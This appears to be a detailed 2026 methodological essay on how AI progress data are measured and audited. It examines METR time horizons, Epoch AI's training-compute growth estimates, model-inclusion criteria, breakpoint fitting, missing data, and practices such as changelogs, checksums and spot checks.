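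The November update allows a rough check of the three doubling times. Starting from 12 hours, they imply horizons of about 25, 37 and 63 hours by early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, available that month, reached about a work week, or 40 hours, which is closest to the middle prediction. This is weak evidence for a doubling time of 131 days, because the tasks had changed and the error range for Opus 4.6 alone includes all three predictions.

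Some forecasts also assume that each doubling will be easier than the last. METR warns in its note that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to this assumption. Changing the one parameter that controls it moves the predicted arrival of an AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, a much larger effect than any revision to the horizons. Existing data provide little evidence about what that parameter's value should be.

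By November 2026 the same group was using a different METR estimate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from METR's judgement that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The group calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7x, which matches 2^0.8, and moved its forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. The same calculation then gives 1.2x to 2.4x for AI's contribution, a range wide enough to support very different forecasts.

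Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts overstate what models can do at work. Naam compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR did not measure the extrapolated horizons, which other people had derived from the models' ECI scores. It had also already warned that horizons vary greatly between kinds of work. The comparison therefore counts more against the forecasts than against METR's measurements.

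A constant 33-fold gap would only delay a forecast. It equals about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, forecasters can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed delay, because METR's growth rate, as well as its horizons, would be too high for real work.

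## Which models are included and how the growth line is fitted

Even if every record in a dataset is right, the growth rate depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose developers release one large and one small model each year for five years. Training compute grows 4x a year for both sizes, and the small model always uses a hundredth as much as the large one. A line fitted to all ten models shows growth of 4x a year. If the dataset lacks the small models from the last two years, a line fitted to the other eight shows growth of 7.5x a year.

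Real datasets can have this fault in their coverage of the newest models. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but may take months to add less prominent ones.

### Inclusion and notability

Epoch AI includes a model in its database if the model has reliable documentation, learns from data, and has been trained. The last condition excludes one historically important work on reinforcement learning because it was purely theoretical. Many analyses use only the "notable" models, which make up 1,128 of the 3,731 records. A model is notable if it meets any one of a set of criteria, which have changed since Sevilla and colleagues assembled the original data.

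| Criterion | 2022 paper | Guide from early 2024 | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Training cost | – | – | Over $1 million, or 1% of the costliest model's if that is higher |
| Use | Notable deployment | Significant use | Over 1 million monthly users |
| State of the art | Important advance | Improvement on a recognised benchmark | Best performance on a task of genuine interest |
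| Historical importance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers' judgement | For models since 2020 | – | Yes |

It is hard to tell when the criteria changed. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, written when the notable list had just over 800 models, already mentions high training costs. Epoch AI's FAQ still gives the citation threshold as 1,000 in two answers but includes the cost criterion in a third. Neither change appears in the database's changelog.

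Both changes probably make the measured trend steeper. Papers take years to collect 5,000 citations, so the higher threshold mostly excludes recent academic models, which tend to be small. The cost criterion adds models because they used a lot of compute, which is what the trend tracks. Epoch AI puts the training cost of Llama 2-70B at $1.10 million, so in mid-2023 a model trained on similar hardware could qualify with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Few early models used that much, so the criterion mainly adds recent, high-compute models. Outsiders can't easily check which models qualify this way, because only 225 records include a cost.

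Epoch AI's growth estimates for notable models are consistent with such an effect but do not establish it. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which used data up to May 2024 and the old citation threshold, found growth of 4.1x a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. A later analysis of 428 notable models gives 4.7x in its results table, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although its headline figure is 4.4x. The intervals overlap, and many new models came out between the two analyses.

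The later analysis also counts some training runs more than once. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, appears with three models built on it (Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM), each with 2.5 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nearly all of that compute comes from the same original run. Counting it four times gives PaLM extra weight and makes the interval too narrow, because the calculation treats the four records as independent.

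### Frontier models

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release. However, the database field that marks frontier models uses the top five, as does Epoch AI's newest growth estimate. The choice of cutoff has little effect on the long-run trend. When Epoch AI tried every cutoff from 5 to 20, growth between 2010 and May 2024 stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year.

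In an earlier definition, Sevilla and colleagues picked out unusually large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. A model qualified if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models of about the same date. Applied to the 2024 data, this definition gives growth of 3.7x a year, compared with 5.3x for the top ten. Over five years, compute growing at the higher rate would increase six times as much.

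Epoch AI prefers the top-ten rule partly because small models affect it less. Under the old definition, adding many small models lowers the average for their period, so a mid-sized model can become "large-scale" without any change to its own record. Small models can't change which models are in the top ten once the dataset contains ten larger ones.

### Three growth rates for training compute

| | OpenAI (2018) | Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | Epoch AI (November 2026) |
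|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 15 systems | 98 systems | Top five language models at release |
| Period | 2012–2018 | 2010–2022 | Since 2020 |
| Selection | Well known, compute-heavy for their time, and well documented | Notable, without low-compute outliers | Training compute |
| Doubling time | 3.4 months | 5.6 months | 5.2 months |
| Yearly growth | 11.5x | 4.4x | 5x |

OpenAI's post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, according to the quotation in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. The later change to 3.4 months raises the implied yearly growth from 10.8x to 11.5x.

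The difference in periods explains about 80% of the gap between OpenAI's rate and the 2022 rate, and the choice of systems and differences in the compute estimates explain the rest. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to September 2012 to December 2017, roughly OpenAI's period, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 models. Extending the data to February 2022 lengthened it to 5.7 months. In doublings per year, the rates are 3.5 for OpenAI, 3.2 for the matched period and 2.1 for the longer period. The doubling time for the matched period is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months.

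Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months up to December 2017 and 4.5 months afterwards, but 5.7 months for the whole period. Growth can be slower overall than in either part because the second fitted line starts about 20 times lower than the first one ends. The first part ends with several huge game-playing systems, while the second begins with many ordinary models.

Sevilla and colleagues think that OpenAI mixed regular models with a new group of very large ones that appeared in late 2015. Their figures support this only in part. Without the very large models, the doubling time is 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and 4.2 months afterwards, but still 5.7 months overall. The line for regular models also drops by a factor of about five at the boundary, so the sample must have changed in some other way too.

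The 2022 rate for notable models is close to the 5x a year in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, but the two rates cover different groups of models. The 2022 paper's closest equivalent to today's frontier is its group of 16 very large models, whose compute doubled every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3x a year. The estimates with data up to 2024 help explain the gap between 2.3x and 5x.

| Models | Yearly growth |
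|---|---|
| Very large models, late 2015 to 2022 | 2.3x |
| Top ten since 2018, including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 3.3x |
| Top ten since 2018, without those two | 4.2x |
| Top ten language models, mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x |
| Top five language models since 2020 (newest estimate) | 5x |

Taking the changes in this order, the new definition, the changed period and the additional data together explain nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Removing two systems explains just under 30%, and switching to recent language models explains the remaining quarter. The newest estimate is the same as the 2024 one, so the later data have not noticeably changed the rate.

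### The influence of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system from October 2017 that plays the board game Go, was one of the latest systems in OpenAI's chart. It used the most training compute of any system there, about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet in 2012. Calculating from those two systems alone gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, almost the same as OpenAI's published rate.

Starting a series with AlphaGo Zero can also make growth look very slow. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and concluded that growth had stalled.

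Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master from its preferred frontier trend, partly because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Its later list of notable models includes both, but puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 200 times less than OpenAI's figure. This lower value, which probably leaves out the simulated games, reverses the apparent slowdown.

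| Pair of models | Doubling time with the 2018 or 2021 figures | Doubling time with Epoch AI's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero | 3.3 months | 5.8 months |
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | 54 months | 3.5 months |

Neither pair is a good way to estimate a trend, but a fitted line can hide the same problem. With a single straight line through the top-ten models, removing AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master barely changes the growth rate, from 5.26x to 5.30x a year, because both are near the middle of the period. If the line can bend in 2018, they are at the bend and have much more influence. Growth after the bend is 3.3x a year with them and 4.2x without them.

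### Choosing a breakpoint

A breakpoint is a date at which the fitted line changes slope. If the breakpoint is at time τ, a line with one bend is

log C(t) = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it. Some versions also allow a sudden jump in level. A bent line always fits the past at least as well as a straight one, so researchers need a rule for when the improvement justifies the extra complexity. Epoch AI mainly uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

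BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of fitted quantities, n is the number of models and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted line. The line with the lowest BIC is selected. With 60 models, an extra quantity lowers the BIC only if it makes the data more than about 7.7 (√60) times as likely.

Epoch AI used this method to compare Chinese models with others, based on its database as of 7 January 2025. It removed the two AlphaGo systems and models fine-tuned separately from another model. It then selected the running top ten in each group and kept only the language and multimodal models since 2018. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

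Epoch AI selected the top ten before it selected language models, so it left out most early language models, which were far below the frontier. The 2024 analysis instead ranked language models only against each other, and a straight line fitted to those from June 2017 onward showed growth of 10x a year. Much of that growth came from language models catching up with other kinds of AI.

The program tested every month as a possible breakpoint, as long as each segment had at least ten models. If two kinds of line had BIC values within 2 of each other, Epoch AI chose the one that better predicted models held out of the fit. If those predictions differed by less than 5%, it chose the simpler line. For Chinese models, these rules led to a line with a bend in October 2021 and growth of 2.9x a year afterwards. For the other models, they led to a straight line with growth of 4.8x a year.

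Epoch AI acknowledges that the minimum of ten models is somewhat arbitrary. With a minimum of five, the fitted line for the non-Chinese models bends in late 2019, apparently because the looser limit allows a slightly better fit, and growth after the bend is 4.4x a year. The same compute figures give 4.8x a year with a minimum of ten. Over four years, compute would grow 531-fold at 4.8x a year and 375-fold at 4.4x.

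| Method | Chinese models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's preferred fit | 2.9x | 4.8x |
| Minimum of five models per segment | Not reported | 4.4x |
| Lowest BIC, without the other rules | 3.5x | 4.3x |
| Record-setting models only, since late 2021 | 3.1x | 4.2x |

The 4.8x and 4.4x figures differ partly because they cover different periods. The 4.8x figure comes from a straight line that averages growth since 2018, while 4.4x comes from a bent line that separates out the faster growth before late 2019. A forecaster who expects recent conditions to continue has reason to prefer 4.4x, but only a few early models support the bend.

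Compute grew faster outside China under every method, so this conclusion is fairly secure. The size of the difference is less certain, because the ratio between the two groups grows by 66% a year under the preferred fit but by 23% under the lowest-BIC fit.

### What the intervals leave out

Epoch AI calculates the intervals for this comparison by bootstrapping. A program draws 60 models at random from the 60 non-Chinese models, returning each model to the pool before the next draw. Some models therefore appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The program then runs the whole fitting process on this sample, including the choice of breakpoint. It repeats both steps 1,000 times, and the middle 90% of the results form each interval.

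A wide interval means the result depends heavily on a few models. In the 2024 analysis, a line with one bend gave recent growth of 5.6x a year for notable models, with an interval from 3.9x to 107,494x. In some draws the bend must have fallen near the end of the data, where a few models released close together can produce almost any slope. Epoch AI kept the straight line for notable models.

Bootstrapping only resamples the models in the sample, so it can't account for models that nobody recorded, errors that many records share, or a different choice of sample. The 2024 interval is 3.7x to 4.6x for notable models and 4.9x to 5.7x for frontier models. These intervals don't overlap, although both come from the same database. Each describes the uncertainty for one group, not for the growth of training compute in general.

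Ordinary bootstrapping also treats each compute figure as exact. To allow for error, Sevilla and colleagues multiplied every figure by a random factor between ½ and 2 in each repetition. This is a smaller margin than the factor of 3 in Epoch AI's narrowest current confidence label.

Predicting the training compute of later models is a harder test of a growth rate. Epoch AI found that growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 gives 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimate for that model is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Gemini Ultra was already in the data behind the growth rates, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

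Epoch AI also fitted trends using only data from before GPT-3, which gave growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extended to December 2023, those rates give 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first is almost three times too low for Gemini Ultra, and the second is more than five times too high. Growth from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra was about 4.3x a year, outside the 90% intervals for both trends. One pair of models is a noisy test, but a forecaster in 2020 who chose the wrong group would have been further off than either interval suggested.

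### Missing values and late additions

Missing values can change an estimated growth rate even if the recorded values are accurate. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and training time 1.53x. Multiplied together, these give 3.6x a year, but recorded training compute grew 4.2x a year. The main reason for the gap is that different models lack different values, so the three rates come from different samples. Using only models with all three values, Epoch AI found growth of 4.3x a year.

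The problem is more serious when the largest developers stop disclosing, because the missing models define the frontier. Suppose the largest training run grows 5x a year and a dataset has one record for each of seven years. In the last two years, the largest developer publishes nothing, and the largest recorded run is a third of the true maximum. A fitted line then shows growth of 4.1x a year. A top-ten rule does not prevent this, because smaller models take the missing models' places.

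Something similar may be happening now. Epoch AI's list of notable models with compute figures has 17 entries after GPT-4.5 (February 2025), running to September 2025, and none is a closed language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In a summary published in or after July 2026, Epoch AI still gives Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had kept growing 5x a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either growth slowed sharply or larger runs are missing from the data. Missing data seems more likely, given how little the leading companies disclose, but the records aren't enough to tell.

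For the Chinese comparison, Epoch AI filled some of these gaps by estimating the compute of 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores. Adding them did not noticeably change the results. This supports relying on the January 2025 data, in which most large models still had other kinds of estimate, but it is weaker support for trends in 2026, which would depend much more on benchmark-based estimates.

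The published counts also make it hard to tell how much data was missing from that comparison. Epoch AI reports that 2,233 of 2,361 models remained after it removed those without a date or a compute figure. But its database, which is now much larger, has compute figures for only 1,429 models, so the 2,233 almost certainly include many that lack a compute figure. This shouldn't affect the growth rates, because a model without a compute figure can't be ranked in the top ten.

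Late additions can change whether older models count as frontier models. On Epoch AI's list of notable models, Chinchilla ranks fifth by compute at its release in March 2022, so it qualifies if the frontier is defined as the top five. If Epoch AI added one larger model from before that date, Chinchilla would fall to sixth and no longer qualify, although its own record would be unchanged. The added model would also raise the compute that later releases needed to reach the top five, until five models larger than it had come out.

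Duplicates have the same effect. Meta's LLaMA-65B ranks 11th on that list at its release in February 2023, just outside a top-ten frontier. Without the three models built on PaLM, it would rank eighth. A late addition makes growth look slower if it falls near the start of the series, because it raises the early end of the line, and faster if it falls near the end.

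## Making AI progress data auditable

An outsider can find a duplicate or a late addition only if the publisher records where each value came from and when it changed. Most of the practices that make this possible take little effort, and Epoch AI already follows many of them. Its documentation still contains several errors that simple checks would catch, including one in the record of OpenAI's corrected revenue.

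### Auditing one revenue record

Epoch AI's record "OpenAI September 50B" has an as-of date of 30 September 2026 but a report date of 8 September. Unless the figure is a forecast, no source can report September's revenue three weeks before the month ends. The documentation still showed these dates on 4 December.

The record's note cites a Financial Times article. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story dated 8 October, credits the Financial Times with reporting the figure first. The note also contradicts the report date, because according to the note the article supersedes figures from 29 September. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that day that OpenAI was nearing $70 billion. The correct report date is therefore 8 October, and someone probably typed the wrong month.

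One rule would have caught this:

report date ≥ as-of date, unless the figure is a forecast

A spreadsheet can apply this check to the whole table in seconds. The mistake doesn't affect revenue trends, which use the as-of date, but it could invalidate a test of past forecasts. If a researcher wanted to give a forecasting method only the data that was public on 15 September, filtering by report date would include the $50 billion figure about three weeks before the press reported it.

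The rule misses subtler errors. Epoch AI's example of a staff record gives OpenAI 52 employees, with both dates set to 31 December 2016. The source is OpenAI's 2016 tax form, which OpenAI couldn't have filed before the year ended. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton et al., 2025) links to the form, whose document number begins with 2017. The record still passes because its two dates are equal. The form also counts everyone employed at any time in 2016, while the database defines this type of record as a count of full-time, permanent staff, so the true number at the end of the year may have been lower than 52. A date check can't detect this difference in definitions, though a person who read the note could.

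### Source links and notes

A source link lets a reader check whether a figure was copied correctly, and a note lets them repeat the calculation. Epoch AI's models database has links for 99% of records and notes for 45%.

The note for Llama 2-70B is detailed enough to confirm where its odd utilisation value came from. Dividing the recorded compute by what Meta's chips could have done in 1,720,320 chip-hours at peak speed gives

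8.1 × 10²³ / (1,720,320 × 3,600 × 312 × 10¹²) = 0.4191975017

This matches the recorded utilisation to all ten digits, so Epoch AI must have derived it from the compute figure.

The documentation displays that compute figure as "8.1e+0", or 8.1 FLOP, probably because the page cut off the exponent. The same record is marked as possibly above 10²³ FLOP, so comparing the two fields would catch the error. In the companies database, the field for OpenAI's latest valuation should contain one number but shows 11, ranging from $14 billion to $1.25 trillion and not in order. A program that checks whether each field holds a single value in a plausible range would flag both errors.

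Notes work less well when they contain information that changes how a record should be used. One funding record lists $100 billion of equity from Nvidia for OpenAI, with the status "Late discussions" and the confidence label "Confident", but its note begins by describing the deal as "Likely cancelled/on hold". Anyone who adds up the equity column without removing unfinished rounds will include the $100 billion. A program can't be expected to interpret the note, so this kind of information needs its own field.

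In 2025, You and colleagues listed a field for the type of revenue, which distinguished annual recurring revenue, annualised revenue, actual yearly revenue and quarterly revenue. The December 2026 list of fields no longer includes it. If the field is also gone from the data, users have to work out from the notes whether a figure is a run rate or a year's revenue.

### Estimation methods and stated confidence

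The models database has a field for how Epoch AI obtained each compute figure. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart page from a nonprofit that publishes data on global problems, lists five options for this field: developer reports, operation counting, hardware, training cost and benchmark scores. Researchers can use the field to filter out the circular estimates based on benchmark scores.

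The method field can also reveal incomplete records. Epoch AI lists a method for 1,449 models but a compute figure for only 1,429, so at least 20 models have a method but no figure. Our World in Data mentions a few models that have a figure but no method.

Our World in Data colours its chart by whether compute was reported or estimated. A model counts as reported if any of its listed methods is "Reported", and as estimated otherwise, even if no method is listed. This helps a casual reader but loses most of the detail. For example, Llama 2-70B, whose compute estimates from two methods agree to within about 9%, gets the same colour as a model whose compute someone inferred from its test scores.

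Confidence labels are most useful when later evidence can prove them wrong. If developers later disclosed the compute of 100 models labelled "Confident", about 90 of the estimates should be within a factor of 3. A much lower share would mean the compilers were overconfident.

Revenue labels can't be tested like this. According to You and colleagues, "Likely" in the companies database means that the figure comes from a credible secondary source, such as a news report with insider sources. The label has no numerical range, and OpenAI's $70 billion would have qualified for the same label as the $50 billion that replaced it. Users of both databases also have to remember that "Likely" means a factor of 10 in one and a kind of source in the other.

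### Code, raw data and intermediate quantities

If a publisher releases its formulas and code, outsiders can find mistakes in the method as well as in individual values. Without the raw data, they may have to reconstruct it, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with the data from Chinchilla's training runs.

A published formula can also show that a precise-looking number is a rough estimate. The record for Llama 2-70B gives the power draw of its training hardware as 795,557 watts. Epoch AI calculates this field as

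power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × facility overhead

With 1,000 chips of 400 watts each, a server overhead of 1.82 and a facility overhead of about 1.093 for mid-2023, the formula gives about 795,700 watts, within 0.02% of the recorded value. But the calculation doesn't measure Meta's electricity use. The server overhead comes from the specifications of a server built for a later chip, and the facility overhead from Google's data centres. With the formula, readers can see that only the first digit or so of the result is reliable.

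Epoch AI went furthest towards auditable data with its dataset on who uses the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) dates the first release to 3 September 2026. The data cover OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, and measure each developer's computing capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, the inputs include the developers' disclosures of power capacity, financial filings, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of data centres.

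The estimates come from Monte Carlo models. A program draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates the developer's capacity, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* uses the median result as the central estimate and the 5th and 95th percentiles as the bounds of the 90% interval. Epoch AI also publishes every intermediate quantity in a separate file.

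That file lets readers change an input and recalculate the estimate. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or about 1.57 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. In a simplified calculation at that rate, a developer with 2 gigawatts would have 1.27 million H100-equivalents. A reader with evidence that the developer's newer chips need only 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent could replace that input and get 1.54 million. The reader could not make this correction if Epoch AI had published only the final number.

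Intermediate quantities also show which assumptions several estimates share. If the power per chip were too high by the same proportion for all five developers, every total would be too low but the ranking would be right. The intervals do not guard against such a mistake, because they reflect only the ranges that Epoch AI entered, which it acknowledges involve some guesswork. The written methodology can also be out of date, since Epoch AI keeps the latest models in a code repository. A careful user would therefore cite both the code version and the date of the data.

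### Old versions and changelogs

Epoch AI updates its models file every day. Two researchers who download it a month apart can get different results from identical code, and neither can find out why unless somebody kept both files. In early 2024, Epoch made a backup on the first day of each month, but stored it in its own Google Drive. Researchers can guard against this by publishing the exact file they used, or at least its checksum, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change.

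Our World in Data keeps public copies of its charts, each frozen at a stated date, so that authors can cite the version they saw. Such copies are also needed for measures that get revised, such as METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, which each have two versions, because without the old values a revision would look like progress.

Old versions of a dataset need reliable dates. In early December 2026, Our World in Data's page for Epoch AI's models showed both "Last updated March 12, 2025" and "Retrieved on November 26, 2026". The first date appears to come from the dataset's version label, which is 12 March 2025. According to Our World in Data's *Automatic snapshot updates*, its automatic system overwrites a dataset with each update but keeps the original version label. Someone who trusted the first date would think the data were 20 months older than they are.

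A changelog should explain what changed between versions. In May 2026, the changelog of Epoch AI's models database had three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. The table compares these entries with the differences between Epoch's early 2024 guide and later documentation.

| Subject | Early 2024 | Later documentation | Changelog up to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels | Described in words | 90% intervals | Recorded in June 2024 |
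| Frontier models | No such field | Top five or top ten, depending on the page | "Clarified" in May 2025 |
| Training cost as a criterion for notability | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Citations needed for notability | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 | Not mentioned |
| Unit of training cost | 2020 dollars | 2023 dollars | Not mentioned |
| "Exclude" field | Listed | Not listed | Not mentioned |
| "Last modified" field | Listed | Not listed | Not mentioned |

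The changelog certainly omits the cost criterion, because Epoch AI had already described it in April 2025. It may also omit the increase in the citation threshold. The 5,000 figure was in the inclusion rules by June 2026, but Epoch AI could have raised the threshold after the May copy of the changelog.

Some of these omissions could mislead a user. American consumer prices rose by about 18% between 2020 and 2023, so combining old and new cost figures would create a false jump of about that size. Epoch used the "Exclude" field to keep families of similar models from dominating a statistical analysis. A similar field could have prevented the analysis of notable models from counting PaLM's original training run four times. The "Last modified" field showed when someone last edited a record, which is the first thing to check when a result changes unexpectedly.

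The word "clarified" in the May 2025 entry is also too vague to show whether Epoch AI changed the cutoff for frontier models from ten to five or only reworded it. A useful entry would give the old rule, the new rule and the number of records affected. The earlier guide's edit history had eight entries from July 2023 to February 2024, but the current changelog starts after them.

### Comparing successive releases

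A program can find changes that nobody wrote down. Our World in Data checks many of its sources daily and prepares an update for a person to review when a file has changed. Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026) compares its copies of Epoch AI's data from 19 and 30 August 2026.

| Change | Model | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Added | MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion parameters, no compute figure |
| Added | LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion parameters, 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
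| Added | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion parameters, no compute figure |
| Removed | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 1.6 trillion parameters, no compute figure |
| Edited | Qwen 3.8 Max | Domain changed from language to multiple domains |

These changes barely affected the trends. The end points of the fitted line for training compute since 2010 imply growth of 4.275x a year before the update and 4.278x after it. For parameters, the line's value for late August 2026 rose by 2.4%, but the growth rate still rounded to 2.2x a year.

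The comparison also makes the new records easy to check. LongCat-2.0 has 35 trillion training tokens. Dividing its training compute by six times that number gives 48 billion parameters, so Epoch AI evidently used an active parameter count rather than the total of 1.6 trillion. The compute estimate is only 0.8% above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, far too close to determine whether the model actually exceeds it.

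One addition looks like a duplicate. "2.4T-A95B" means 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters, which is the size of Qwen3.8-Max. The data already included that model as "Qwen 3.8 Max", dated 20 days earlier. The database probably has one record for the model's launch and another for the release of its weights.

Our World in Data's tool gave no warning about this. It ranked the removed model and the edited domain as the most serious changes, because it treats any loss of data as serious and can't score changes in text. The comparison also doesn't show why DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 disappeared. Epoch AI may have merged it with another version, decided it wasn't notable, or removed it by mistake.

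Automatic checks can lead to corrections. Our World in Data's *Spotting and fixing data issues* describes how staff found an unexpected spike after updating a dataset. They traced it to the organisation that had supplied the data, which confirmed the error and fixed it.

The settings of such tools affect which changes they detect. Our World in Data's *etl*, the manual for its data software, describes one command that by default ignores relative differences of up to 5%. With that setting, it would have missed OpenAI's revision of a doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months. Another command checks for changes in the files behind each dataset, and does not detect when an update to shared code alters the results. Comparing releases cannot reveal an error that was there from the start, such as a report date that someone mistyped when creating the record.

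### Measured error rates

Few publishers of AI trend data state how often their records are wrong. Epoch AI does so for its automatic labelling of number formats, and reports a 4% error rate on 192 test models, or about eight mistakes. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%.

An error rate doesn't show how much the errors matter. If someone compiling the dataset used the wrong number format in a hardware estimate for a V100, the compute figure could be off by a factor of eight. If 4% of the records were eight times too high and spread evenly over the years, the fitted line would be about 9% too high but have the right slope. If the language model made more mistakes on recent papers, the slope would change too. A more informative test would report errors by year and by their effect on the final figure.

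Random spot checks could also provide error rates for other fields. If a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. Epoch's 2024 guide called for periodic spot checks and included instructions to look for models that were much larger or smaller than their peers. Reviewers were not expected to repeat all the work.

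But a spot check finds only the errors that the reviewer can recognise. Second reviews of FrontierMath problems found errors in about 1 in 20, and the later audit corrected or removed 42%. Checking a date against a news article is much easier than checking a research-level proof, so spot checks of revenue records are unlikely to miss as many errors. Compute estimates for undocumented models may be closer to the mathematics problems in how hard they are to check.

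### Documentation standards

Several existing standards could help publishers record this information consistently. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru and colleagues proposed that a dataset's creators answer questions about its purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The maintenance questions include whether there is a list of errors and whether old versions will remain available. A datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, so it would reveal a missing archive but not a wrong date in one record.

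W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, can describe the history of a single value. It has three elements: entities, such as a figure or a document; activities, such as a calculation; and agents, the people or organisations responsible. For Llama 2-70B, Meta's chip-hours and the compute estimate would be entities, Epoch AI's calculation an activity, and Epoch AI the agent. A link from utilisation back to the compute estimate would have shown users that the utilisation value was not a measurement.

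The industry group MLCommons introduced Croissant in 2024 as a machine-readable format for describing a dataset's files and fields. A Croissant description can include each file's checksum, the type of value a field should hold, and whether the field may contain a list. A program that checked the data against such a description could have rejected the 11 valuations.

Every Eval Ever is a shared format for evaluation results that records each score with information about the model, the source of the result, the metric and the test settings. If OpenAI and Epoch AI had published their o3 scores in this format, readers could at least have seen which test conditions differed and which were not reported. It can't include details that a developer chooses not to disclose.

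The main benefit of these standards is that software can find gaps and contradictions without anyone reading thousands of notes, though following them doesn't make a figure correct.

### Costs and limits

Confidential sources are the hardest problem for revenue data. The Reuters story on KSL relies on one anonymous source, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The Financial Times, Reuters and Axios all reported the $50 billion figure on the same day, but an outsider can't tell whether they had different sources. A database can still record the type of source and the report's exact wording. Reuters wrote that the figure was "almost" $50 billion, a qualifier that "OpenAI September 50B" omits.

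Benchmark owners keep their problems secret for a different reason, which is that developers may train on published problems and make the test useless. But secrecy also keeps readers from finding errors, as one reader did in a public FrontierMath example. Owners can keep the problems hidden and still allow some outside checks by giving independent experts access, publishing the number of problems corrected in each version, and releasing a checksum of the hidden file. The checksum would later show whether anyone had changed the file, though not whether its answers are right.

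Staff time limits how many records publishers can check. If checking a record takes 15 minutes, checking all 3,731 models once would take about 930 hours, or 23 working weeks. The 138 models that Epoch AI marks as frontier would take about 35 hours, and the 74 revenue reports less than 19. Publishers should therefore check the newest and largest records first, because errors in those records distort growth rates most. Automatic checks for dates, ranges and missing fields take almost no staff time to rerun after every update.

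The easiest improvements would be to run those rules, keep a public copy of each monthly release, and write a proper changelog entry whenever a definition changes. Documenting the full provenance of every old record would take far more work and would rarely change a trend.

| Practice | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source links and notes | Copying mistakes, lost context, values derived from other estimates | A source that is itself wrong |
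| Separate as-of and report dates | Impossible dates, use of information before it was public | Wrong dates in a possible order |
| Estimation method | Circular analysis, estimates mistaken for disclosures | Bad inputs to a suitable method |
| Stated confidence | False precision, overconfident compilers | Errors shared by many records |
| Code, raw data and intermediate quantities | Faulty formulas and curve fits, hidden assumptions | Bias in how the data were collected |
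| Retained old versions | Revisions mistaken for progress | Errors present in every version |
| Changelog | Changed definitions mistaken for real trends | Changes that nobody wrote down |
| Comparison of releases | Unannounced additions, removals and edits | Errors present from the start, reasons for a change |
| Range and type checks | Lost exponents, several values in one field | Plausible but wrong values |
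| Random spot checks | Unknown error rates | Errors that reviewers can't recognise |
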